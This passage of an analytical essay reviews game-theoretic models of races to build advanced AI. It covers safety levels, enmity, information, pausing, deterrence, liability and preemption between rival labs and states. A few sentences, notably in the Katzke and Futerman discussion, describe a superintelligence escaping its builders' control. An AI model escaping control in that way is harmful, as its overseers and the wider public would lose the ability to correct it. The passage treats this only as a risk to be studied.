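When *e* and *µ* are both 1, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of 1/2. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety level equal to half of it. The more capable of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's safety level averages 1/3. With public information, the average lead is 1/3, and so is the winner's average safety level. The probability of disaster is 2/3 in each of the last two cases.

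Doubling *µ* or halving the enmity *e* lowers every one of these risks. With no information or public information, the two changes have the same effect because only the ratio of *µ* to *e* matters. With private information, halving *e* helps less than doubling *µ*. In all three rows, the teams are safest with no information, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues.

In *A model of AI development*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader attributed the zeros in the table to a first-order approximation and wanted the exact value, which might still be too high. The zeros are exact within the model. The tiny cut *ε* is used only to find the equilibrium. The risk vanishes because a safety level of 1 means total safety by definition, and teams can sometimes choose that level and still compete. But the reader was right to worry about the definition, because no real developer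 can be certain of safety. A zero in the table is better read as "as safe as anyone knows how to make it", which may not be very safe.

Bova and colleagues show how the Windfall Clause could move a race from one row of the table to another. Under this proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), AI developers would commit to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. This leaves the firms less to compete for, which has the same effect on their choices as lower enmity. If two firms with *e* and *µ* both at 1 pledge half the prize, and each values the donations as highly as its own success, they behave as if *e* were 0.5. The risk then falls from 0.67 to 0.42 with public information, and from 0.50 to zero with no information. Firms that cared less about the good causes would have to pledge more to get the same result.

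### Why the risk falls as capability matters more

A higher *µ* reduces the risk in all three versions of the race, for different reasons. When teams know nothing, giving up a given amount of safety raises their chance of winning by less, so they give up less. When teams know only their own capability, a given team behaves as it did before, but the winner is likely to be a more capable team, and more capable teams are more careful. When capabilities are public, the gap between the top two teams is likely to be wider, and the leader can use the extra lead to take more precautions.

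At the other extreme, as *µ* approaches 0, the teams become practically identical in capability and the slightest cut in precautions is enough to win. The only equilibrium is then to take no precautions. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 0.1, the risk is 0.95 with no information and 0.97 with either private or public information. If *µ* is 4, the risk is zero with no information, 0.08 with private information and 0.23 with public information. The risk with public information falls slowly because a danger remains whenever two able teams happen to be close in capability.

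Armstrong and colleagues think that technology largely determines *µ* and that people can do little to change it. They suggest that the best hope may be to direct research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. This may be too pessimistic, even within their model. Since *µ* compares the range of capability with how much total safety would slow a team, it rises if precautions take less time. Research that halves the time a team loses to testing doubles *µ* without changing any team's capability. In the first row of the table, that would take the risk from 0.50 to zero for teams with no information and from 0.67 to 0.42 for teams with public information. Every team would have to be able to use this research, because the model assumes that safety slows all teams equally.

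### What the model takes for granted

The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) added a condition to the abstract, that the results show how to make AI development safer only if they persist in "more realistic models and analysis". Several of the model's simplifications matter a great deal.

The model's most important assumption is that every team races. A team can be as careful as it likes, but it cannot stay out, and the model has no payoff for a world in which nobody builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues therefore assume the participation claim, that rivals will keep developing AI even if they all fear the outcome. Because they do not test this claim, none of their results can count as evidence for it. Later models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh let competitors pause.

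A small extension of the model suggests that the assumption that every team takes part matters. Suppose two teams have no information, and *e* and *µ* are both 0.5. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5. A team gets 0.5 on average when it wins and 0.25 when it loses, so its expected payoff is 0.375. If one team publicly withdraws, the other has no reason to skimp on safety, so it chooses total safety and succeeds. The team that withdrew gets 1 − *e*, or 0.5, which is more than it would expect from competing. (Each would still rather the other withdrew, since the remaining team gets 1.) With an enmity of 1, however, a team that withdraws gets nothing, so it would rather race. It is therefore reasonable to assume that bitter enemies will all take part, but much less reasonable to assume this of less hostile teams.

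Tomasik, one of the first writers to use the model's results, draws a similar conclusion about the extreme case in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He writes that there would be no point in having the race if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. In the model, teams with an enmity of 0 still race, but they take every precaution.

The model also assumes that the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. Bostrom later described capability in the model as including luck. This works well enough when nobody knows the capabilities, since an unknown draw can represent luck as easily as skill, but it works badly when capabilities are public, because the leader then knows its luck in advance. If a narrow lead only somewhat improved a team's odds of winning, a team would gain less from a small cut in safety, and even a clear leader could lose.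 *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between AI labs this way, with earlier arrival improving a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize but not guaranteeing it.

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once. A reader in the 2013 discussion wondered what would happen over several rounds, in which each team's decisions could reveal what it thought about its own capability and the risks. In *AI arms race*, a 2017 LessWrong discussion in which Armstrong took part, another reader objected that a lab's investment in safety may change radically over time, and could rise a great deal if its leaders came to believe that their current work might destroy humanity. This objection is serious because a lab that sprints for years and becomes careful in the final months may lose little time and still take most of the precautions that matter, and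 a single number chosen at the start can't represent this. But the last months are also when teams are most tempted to overtake a close rival. Armstrong and colleagues had this kind of gradual pressure in mind when they described the ratchet, though they calculated only its end point and not the steps leading to it.

A rival's success is never worse than a disaster, since *e* cannot exceed 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave them out. A government that expected permanent tyranny from its rival might be such a team. A disaster also leaves every team with nothing, including the winner. Bova and colleagues point out that the disaster need not be human extinction, and that an accident that led to a complete ban on the technology would fit. The people in charge do have to care about it, though.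 Miller (2012), in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business that Might Bring About a Technological Singularity*, worries that publicly traded firms may neglect scenarios in which money loses its value, and suggests that private firms with a controlling shareholder are more likely to consider them. In this model, a firm that ignored disaster altogether would choose a safety level of 0.

The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. Shulman and Armstrong had argued earlier that the leading state would tend to be one that had underestimated the danger. The 2013 model leaves out this effect, because its teams differ in ability but not in judgement. The risks in the table are therefore ones that well-informed people would knowingly accept, and mistaken optimism would add to them.

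### Does safety always cost speed?

Readers objected most to the subtraction in the score. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted that safety and capability trade off so neatly in practice. Customers may reward responsible companies, many AI researchers care about safety, and an AI that has to work closely with people for a long time may need to be safe to work well. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was mainly useful for probing assumptions and inspiring richer models.

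A participant in the 2013 discussion made the same complaint more harshly, objecting that the model includes the money saved by skimping on safety but leaves out the money lost through a reputation for accidents and security breaches. Car makers, the participant argued, fit air bags and bumpers because their customers want them. They added that people who want to recruit others to help prevent an AI disaster can get the result they want by choosing which effects to include. Someone else replied that the powerful can manage a reputation without deserving it, citing the Soviet attempt to cover up the Chernobyl accident.

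The objection is right about some precautions, but it weakens the model less than it seems to. As with Vinge's safety claim, *s* can be read as covering only the precautions whose loss of speed outweighs the trust they earn. The argument still holds for these, though the disaster it concerns may be less likely from the outset. Reputation also matters only if the market survives the accident. Air bags sell cars because people hear about crashes and then buy another car, but a disaster that ends the market leaves no customers to punish the firm that caused it.

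Another member of the reading group dismissed Brundage's points for a different reason. They argued that when incentives already favour safety, little depends on what anyone does, so people who want to make a difference should concentrate on cases where incentives don't favour safety. This is a good reason to study those cases, but neither the argument nor the model can show that they are common.

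### A race with one finish line

In the 2017 discussion, one participant thought "arms race" was the wrong name. In an arms race, each side tries to stay stronger than the other in case of a fight. Superintelligence would be a plain race, in which only reaching the goal first matters. A second participant disagreed, because AI companies gain a lot from having the best system at every stage.

The 2013 model has a single prize, at the end of the race. It leaves out the rewards at every stage that made Vinge confident nobody would stop. It also leaves out the money and experience that a team gains from intermediate systems, which could widen an early lead and, with public information, make the leader safer.

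Another participant thought that nothing in the model was specific to AI, and suggested that one could replace AI with a powerful form of bioengineering or a superweapon. A defender of the paper admitted that the model could fit many problems but suspected that AI fits it more naturally than most. In the race for nuclear weapons, the defender argued, coming second was not so bad, and it was unclear what safety the competitors would have been skimping on. Armstrong and colleagues had themselves said that their model could apply to other technology races with a large advantage for whoever finishes first.

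### Where the model came from

The 2013 model shares ideas with Vinge's argument, but none of the seven works in the report's reference list is by Vinge. The list does include Good's 1965 paper on the ultraintelligent machine. It also includes a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Armstrong and colleagues cite for the likely power of the first true AIs. A footnote in Chalmers's paper, which Tomasik quotes, comes close to Vinge's claim about prohibition. Chalmers had asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American military might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. They agreed that it would not, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first.

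The report also does not cite the economics of patent races, an older, separate literature on competitions that reward whoever finishes first. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, identical firms each make a single investment. Each firm's completion date is random but tends to be earlier the more it invests, and the first to finish takes the prize. As more firms compete, each invests less, but the first invention still arrives sooner. Together the firms invest more than would be best for them because none considers how its own effort lowers the others' chances. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let firms build up experience and drop out. In their simplest case, where both firms would lose money if they competed to the end, even a tiny head start can make the follower quit at once if it has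 no way to become the favourite. If the follower can leap ahead, for instance by making a preliminary discovery first or by catching up before the leader notices, the two may compete hard while they are nearly level. Economists were thus studying whether competitors stay in a race decades before the 2013 model, which assumes that they do. But the firms in these patent-race models do not choose a safety level, and they can lose only their money. Gan draws on both traditions, with labs that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them stand to gain.

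## The case that racing is a choice rivals can avoid

Every team in the 2013 model has to race, so the model can't show whether rivals would stop if they had the option. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought rivals could stop and should. In Wired (2000), he worried most about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves and a single accident could keep spreading. He doubted that moving into space would help, because people would take their problems with them, and he thought shields against each technology would be as dangerous as the threats. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge."

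Joy thought an arms race over these technologies would be very hard to end once it began, so he argued for acting early. He also saw an advantage over the builders of the atomic bomb, who were at war with an enemy that might get the bomb first. In 2000 the pressure to build came from habit, the economic system and a competitive need to know, so a country that held back in peacetime would not be surrendering to anyone.

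The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that abandoning broad fields of technology would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people "would have a monopoly on deadly expertise". This is Vinge's claim about prohibition, except that the people who gain the advantage are more dangerous. Kurzweil added that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for people, companies and nations, and that nobody could cancel nanotechnology because it was the result of countless separate projects that all made things smaller.

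Yet Kurzweil accepted a narrower kind of relinquishment. He supported a proposed guideline against nanotechnologists building physical devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He and Joy therefore disagreed mainly about how much to give up. Later proposals for restraint in AI are closer to Kurzweil's version, since most would stop superintelligence and leave ordinary AI alone. His objections are weaker against such a ban, because it would deprive few people of medicine or income, and a terrorist group can't easily hide a huge data centre. But his objections may get stronger with time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

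### When restraint is the best reply

Joy didn't explain why one rival should stop if another might not. For companies, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out what the decision depends on. In their game, a company cooperates by keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it goes on competing in every other way. Let *a* be its payoff if both companies cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. A company that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p* should cooperate if

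*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

More trust helps, and so does a higher *a* or *b* or a lower *c* or *d*. When *a* is greater than *c* and *d* is greater than *b*, the game is a coordination game, and rearranging the inequality gives the trust it requires:

*p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

In the earlier example of two developers, *a* was 3, *b* was 0, *c* was 2 and *d* was 1, which gives a threshold of one half. If liability for accidents reduces the payoff for a company that defects alone by another 1, the threshold falls to one third.

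Askell and colleagues say that AI companies may face a collective action problem, not that they are already in a coordination game. Their definition of the problem is loose enough to include companies that defect only because they expect others to. They are fairly hopeful about solving it, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish each other, though they note that very rapid progress in AI would make the contest more like a single round. Their examples from other industries show mixed results. American nuclear power companies inspect one another through an institute that most observers consider a success, while a similar programme in the chemical industry has done less well. One possible reason is that a government regulator can back up the nuclear institute with sanctions.

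Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the coordination game to states. They accept racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and put their own survival first, but argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible idea. A rival that knows what is coming has a reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its builder if it escaped control, which is most likely during the sudden progress needed for a decisive lead. The few people in command of the system would have the same advantage over their own country, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race.

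A state that believed all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for racing together and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the payoffs for racing alone and holding back alone, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still be good enough. That conclusion depends heavily on the 10, which they chose for illustration. If joint restraint were worth 3, the threshold would again be one half.

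They also give an example of how a rational state could end up racing. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it regards that as equally disastrous. Building is then the smaller risk. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, holding back would be the smaller risk.

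The chance of disaster doesn't have to be very high for joint restraint to be better than building alone. Suppose a state values a world without superintelligence at 0, a safe victory at 1 and a disaster at −*D*. If it builds alone and the chance of disaster is *r*, its expected payoff is (1 − *r*) − *rD*, which is negative when *r* is above 1/(1 + *D*). A state that considers disaster 4 times as bad as victory is good would rather nobody built if the risk is above 20%. If it considers disaster 19 times as bad, a risk above 5% is enough. The state's fear of losing doesn't affect this comparison, since its rival wins in neither case. It does affect how much proof the state will want that its rival has stopped.

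Proof that rivals are keeping an agreement is hard to get. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Treaties work best for weapons that inspectors can easily tell apart from civilian technology and that the economy doesn't depend on. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet rely on the result. This is probably too optimistic, because companies train their most capable models to sell them, and the first superintelligence might be the next version of a commercial product.

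States might instead try to deter one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's superintelligence project, with cyberattacks first and missiles as a last resort. This threat would make racing alone less attractive without requiring much trust. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt it would work for long, as algorithms improve and large data centres become less necessary, and they worry that a mistaken strike could lead to nuclear war. They leave open whether states should try deterrence.

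### A model of two states that can pause

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a disaster has to be before a pause is in a state's own interest. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four main quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead. It is 0 when the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, so *W* does the same job as enmity in the 2013 model.
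- The cost of losing control, *C*, is what each state loses in a disaster, whoever causes it. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* can be much larger.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how easily luck can overturn a lead.

Each state either pauses, with a safety level *s* of 1, or races, with an *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). When only one races, its capability rises by 0.15.

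The formulas in their appendix can be used to calculate the expected payoffs for two equal states with a *W* of 1, a σ of 0.1 and a *C* of 4. If both pause, each has an even chance of a prize worth 1, so each expects 0.50. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but its win carries a 15% chance of disaster. Winning is therefore worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4, or 0.25, and the state expects 0.20. Its paused rival has an 18% chance of winning and a 12% chance of suffering a disaster, so it expects −0.31. If both race, each expects half of 0.25 plus half of −0.60, or about −0.18.

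| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **State races** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

This is a coordination game, and a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 31% likely to pause. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. If *C* is 1, racing alone yields 0.57 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. This falls under what they call Preemption, where the only stable outcome is a race. If *C* is 10, each state does best by pausing even if the other races, which they call Safe Harmony. For two equal states, Preemption turns into Trust when *C* reaches about 1.6, and Trust turns into Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

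The fourth situation, Subversion, requires a gap between the rivals. Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and *C* is 2. The frontrunner does best by pausing whatever the laggard does, because it has a 62% chance of winning even if the laggard races. But racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is enough for the laggard to accept the danger. So the frontrunner pauses, the laggard races, and the risk of disaster is 6%. The laggard gives up racing only when *C* is above about 3.6.

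In this version of the model, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, Trust disappears when the gap is larger than about 0.13. Beyond that gap, any *C* high enough to make the laggard pause in reply to a pause also makes the frontrunner pause whatever the laggard does, so neither has to rely on the other's assurances, which matter most when the two states are nearly level.

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. With *W* at 0.7, two equal states can both pause once *C* reaches 0.8. Raising σ to 0.2 has a similar effect, because a boost of 0.15 adds less to a state's chance of winning when luck matters more. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations one of the states always builds it, so σ is better understood as uncertainty about who will win.

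### What changed from the 2013 model

Roussel and colleagues attribute Trust and Subversion to two changes taken together: a disaster can now be worse than losing the race, and states choose between two policies instead of picking any safety level.

In the 2013 model, a disaster was worth 0, the same as losing to a bitter enemy. Setting *C* to 0 restores that assumption, and two equal states with a *W* of 1 then each race whatever the other does. Equally matched bitter enemies can therefore pause only if a disaster is worse than defeat.

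Now keep the higher cost but let each state choose any safety level, as the teams could in 2013. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, a tiny cut *ε* raises a state's chance of winning by 2.5*ε*. If both states have a safety level of *s*, winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the cut gains 2.5*εs*. But half the time the state would have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of losing 1 + *C*. The gain and the loss are equal when

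*s* = (1 + *C*)/5, up to a maximum of 1.

The states choose a safety level of 0.2 when *C* is 0, 0.4 when it is 1, and total safety when it is 4 or more. For each value of *C*, two equal states settle on one safety level, so they have nothing to coordinate. They become steadily more careful as their fear of disaster grows. The trust problem appears when they can choose only between two distant policies, because a state can no longer respond to a slightly less careful rival by becoming slightly less careful itself. Roussel and colleagues defend the two options on the grounds that governments make coarse decisions. That may be true of a treaty, but a government that regulates its companies has many options in between. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding at least one of these in future work.

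Even if both states pause in this model, one of them still builds a superintelligence, safely, and collects the prize. The model assigns no payoff to a world in which nobody builds one. It therefore shows that self-interest can lead two states to race carefully, which counts against Vinge's safety claim, but it is much weaker evidence about his claim that rivals will keep going. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which firms can stop altogether, tests that claim more directly.

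### The 15% risk and the cost that leaders perceive

The 15% risk comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but that 38% to 51% of researchers in one large survey gave disasters of a comparable scale at least a 10% chance. These estimates are of the danger from AI in general, whereas the risk in the model is the extra danger that comes from racing.

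The number also does two jobs, since a state that accepts a 15% risk gets a boost of 0.15 to its capability. Changing it therefore has two effects. For equal states with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these limits:

| Risk from racing | Both can pause if *C* is at least | Both can race if *C* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier to keep, but it also makes the race harder to leave, because a state that stops alone falls further behind. If recklessness added less speed than the model assumes, keeping a joint pause and leaving a race would both be easier.

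Leaders act on what they believe a disaster would cost, and they may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the declaration signed by 28 countries at Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is better evidence about researchers and the public than about the people who would order a pause. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), report in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump, in one of his first acts in office, rescinded President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report on safety. They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the model's terms, Hegseth considers *C* small compared with *W*. The agreements and pauses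 of late 2026 suggest that some leaders' views may be changing.

The two states may also disagree about *C*. Suppose they are equal, but one believes that *C* is 4 and the other believes it is 1. The state that believes *C* is 1 races whatever its rival does, and the other then does best by racing too, although it would gladly have joined a pause. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race, and with more than two states there would be more chances for one of them to be optimistic. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional players to make a pause harder.

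### Is there a prize to win?

Most of the arguments so far assume that the winner of the race gains an enormous advantage, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think may be false. They accept that very advanced AI could dominate a country that only had today's systems, but think a race between close rivals would probably not produce such a gap. A small lead brings little if decisive superiority requires a large one. Rivals can also catch up by stealing a model, training their own on its answers, or sabotaging the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while stopping a determined major power requires the highest level. An intelligence explosion might open a wide gap quickly, but they argue that it would also make losing control more likely, and a state that had lost control of its AI could not use it to dominate others.

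Lowering the value of the prize only makes the payoff for racing alone equal to the payoff for joint restraint, which is the border between the two games. To cross it, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, mainly because states that cooperate can also share safety research and build trust. This step is less convincing, because two states that merely hold back and watch each other would get few of these benefits. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore partly assume the cooperation that the higher payoff is supposed to explain.

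Arbel and Tokson object to calling AI development a race, because it has no finish line like the Moon landing and a lead shrinks as rivals learn from the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. The release alone proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. On this view, developing AI faster may just speed up competitors too. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. They attribute these leads to factories, capital and practical know-how that rivals can't easily copy. But AI depends on advanced chips too, so a country that controls their supply might keep a lead even if every algorithm leaked.

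Nobody has settled whether a superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues describe analysts who fear that it could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence. They contrast these analysts with the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat even a superintelligence.

Doubts about the prize weaken the case for a reckless sprint, because they suggest a country could recover from losing. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with a σ of 0.1 can sustain a joint pause even when *C* is 0, as long as *W* is below about 0.39. But these doubts don't refute Vinge, who thought every step in automation brings an advantage, not just the last one. Askell and colleagues had already considered a race with no end point, and thought companies would still have reason to hurry, especially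 if they were close together.

It is also unclear whether the two leading countries are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to get there first. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed the sale of some highly capable AI chips to China. Rendall and colleagues, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, worry that talk of a race could start one. This is a real danger in a coordination game, where expecting a rival to race is reason enough to race.

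### Technologies that states have held back from

The United States chose restraint in 1969, when it gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Joy's supporters can cite the American decision as a case of a great power stopping on its own, while Vinge's can cite the Soviet programme as evidence that a rival may not stop.

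The usual objection to such examples is that countries had too little to gain from the technologies. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it lost little security and almost no income by giving up biological ones. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging case. As Joy recounts in Wired, the American programme began out of fear that Hitler would get the bomb, yet it continued after Germany surrendered, probably because the first test was so near. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which grew out of a scheme for states to hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The plan failed amid mutual distrust, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. AI could bring military power as well as the wealth that Kurzweil thought too valuable for any country to refuse.

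Defenders of restraint can answer that the decision depends on how a state compares having the technology alone with nobody having it, not on how much the technology promises. Building the first atomic bombs posed little direct danger to the United States, and the physicists' revised estimate of the chance of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. If superintelligence has even a 5% chance of destroying its builder, a state could prefer that nobody have it. The Manhattan Project doesn't show which a state would choose because, as Shulman and Armstrong pointed out, its leaders never faced that choice.

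There is better precedent for rivals making a competition safer while it continues. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think states would have the same reason to share methods for keeping AI under control, since no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

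## Whether fear of a shared disaster stops a race

The risk of a shared disaster gives rivals a reason to exchange safety methods, but less clearly a reason to stop racing. Only models in which rivals can hold back can test Vinge's participation claim, and their results differ. In some, the size of the disaster doesn't affect what anyone does, while in others a large enough danger ends the race, even between firms that care only about profit.

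### How the disaster drops out of the decision

The best mathematical support for Vinge comes from a preemption game, a contest in which each side wants to act before the other. Two developers can each deploy an AGI that may or may not be safe. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the chance that the AGI is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the loss that each side suffers in a disaster, whoever causes it. The developer that goes first can expect

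*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the one that comes second can expect

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

A developer that is sure its rival is about to deploy has to choose between these two payoffs. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both, so subtracting the second from the first leaves *πV* − *I*. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

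Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 500. The developer that goes first expects to lose 30, and the other expects to lose 100. So each wants to go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

With these numbers, going first beats coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Between these values is the game's "suicide region", where developers go ahead at an expected loss. If the loss from a disaster doubles to 1,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5. A greater danger therefore widens the range of prizes for which developers act against their own interests, and deters neither of them. Vinge predicted much the same of governments in "deadly fear".

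The game also implies that warning shots would not deter anyone. A warning shot is an accident serious enough to frighten people but small enough to leave them able to react. If it doubled everyone's estimate of *D*, nobody's choice would change. It might also make people think AGI is less likely to be safe, but even if *π* fell from 80% to 50%, going first would still be the better choice whenever the prize was worth more than 20.

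A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose each believes that its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Coming second now means an expected loss of 150, so going first is better by 120 instead of 70. If the warning shot then doubles the estimate of *D*, the advantage of going first rises to 170. Greater fear of the disaster therefore gives each developer a stronger reason to go first, because it believes its own AGI is safer.

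A penalty that falls only on the developer that deploys doesn't cancel out. To make developers wait until deployment benefits the two of them jointly, the penalty after a disaster would have to be twice *D*, since each side loses *D*. Nobody could post that much collateral against human extinction, and no court would be left to collect it, so liability is better suited to accidents that people survive. Sharing the prize instead reduces the gain from going first. If the loser received half, going first would bring no advantage to outweigh the downside of deploying.

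### If nobody deploys

The preemption game compares going first with coming second. It leaves out the possibility that the rival would also have waited, in which case nobody deploys and both sides get 0. Let *ρ* be the chance that the rival holds back if the developer does. Holding back then has an expected payoff of −100(1 − *ρ*), which is better than −30 when *ρ* is above 70%. In general, a developer should hold back when

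*ρ* > (*πV* − *I*) / ((1 − *π*)*D*).

The harm from the disaster again affects the decision. If *D* doubles, a 35% chance that the rival will hold back is enough for the developer to hold back too, so a warning shot that both sides take seriously could make a large difference. The cancellation shows that fear won't stop a developer that is certain its rival will go ahead, but Vinge's claim needed proof that the rival will go ahead.

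A defender of the preemption game can reply that AGI will become safer with time, so somebody will eventually want to deploy it. Suppose that in a few years it will have a 95% chance of being safe, and that deploying first will then be worth 60 and deploying second −25. If both developers wait until then and each is equally likely to be first, each can expect 17.5. But a developer that deployed slightly earlier could get almost all of the 60. Its rival can see this and plan to deploy earlier still. If the prize stays the same, repeating this reasoning leads them to deploy when the AGI has only about a 10% chance of being safe.

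This is a serious argument if deployment comes as a surprise and settles the contest at once. It is much weaker if rivals can see each other's preparations and respond, or if they think AGI may never be safe enough to be worth deploying. It also assumes that coming second has no advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may instead delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, though a firm can learn only from accidents it survives.

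### Two firms that can change speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's capability, so they have plenty of time to respond. At full speed, a firm gains one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, the highest capability that researchers know how to make safe, rises by *g* units a year, where *g* is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The hazard may grow as the more capable firm rises further above the threshold. Stopping doesn't remove the hazard at once, because an AI that is too capable for current safety methods stays dangerous until those methods catch up.

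Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by *α*, and each unit of its rival's lowers them by a smaller amount, *β*. If both race, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β* a year. If both pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as the safety threshold, each firm's profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*) a year and there is no danger.

To compare the two, suppose that the firms start level with each other on the threshold and discount future profits at a rate *r*. A stream of profits that grows at a rate *x* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*) times its current yearly amount. Joint pacing is therefore worth

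1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

With joint racing, profits grow faster but may end at any time. A constant hazard *λ* has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily, so joint racing is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left-hand side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. If *g* is 0.5 and *α* − *β* is 0.1 a year, racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and pacing by 5%, so pacing pays when the hazard is at least 5% a year. If racing made profits grow by 40% a year, the cut-off would be 20%.

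The hazard usually rises during a race, so *λ* in this condition is an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the actual hazard does. Patient firms have a higher effective hazard because they give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

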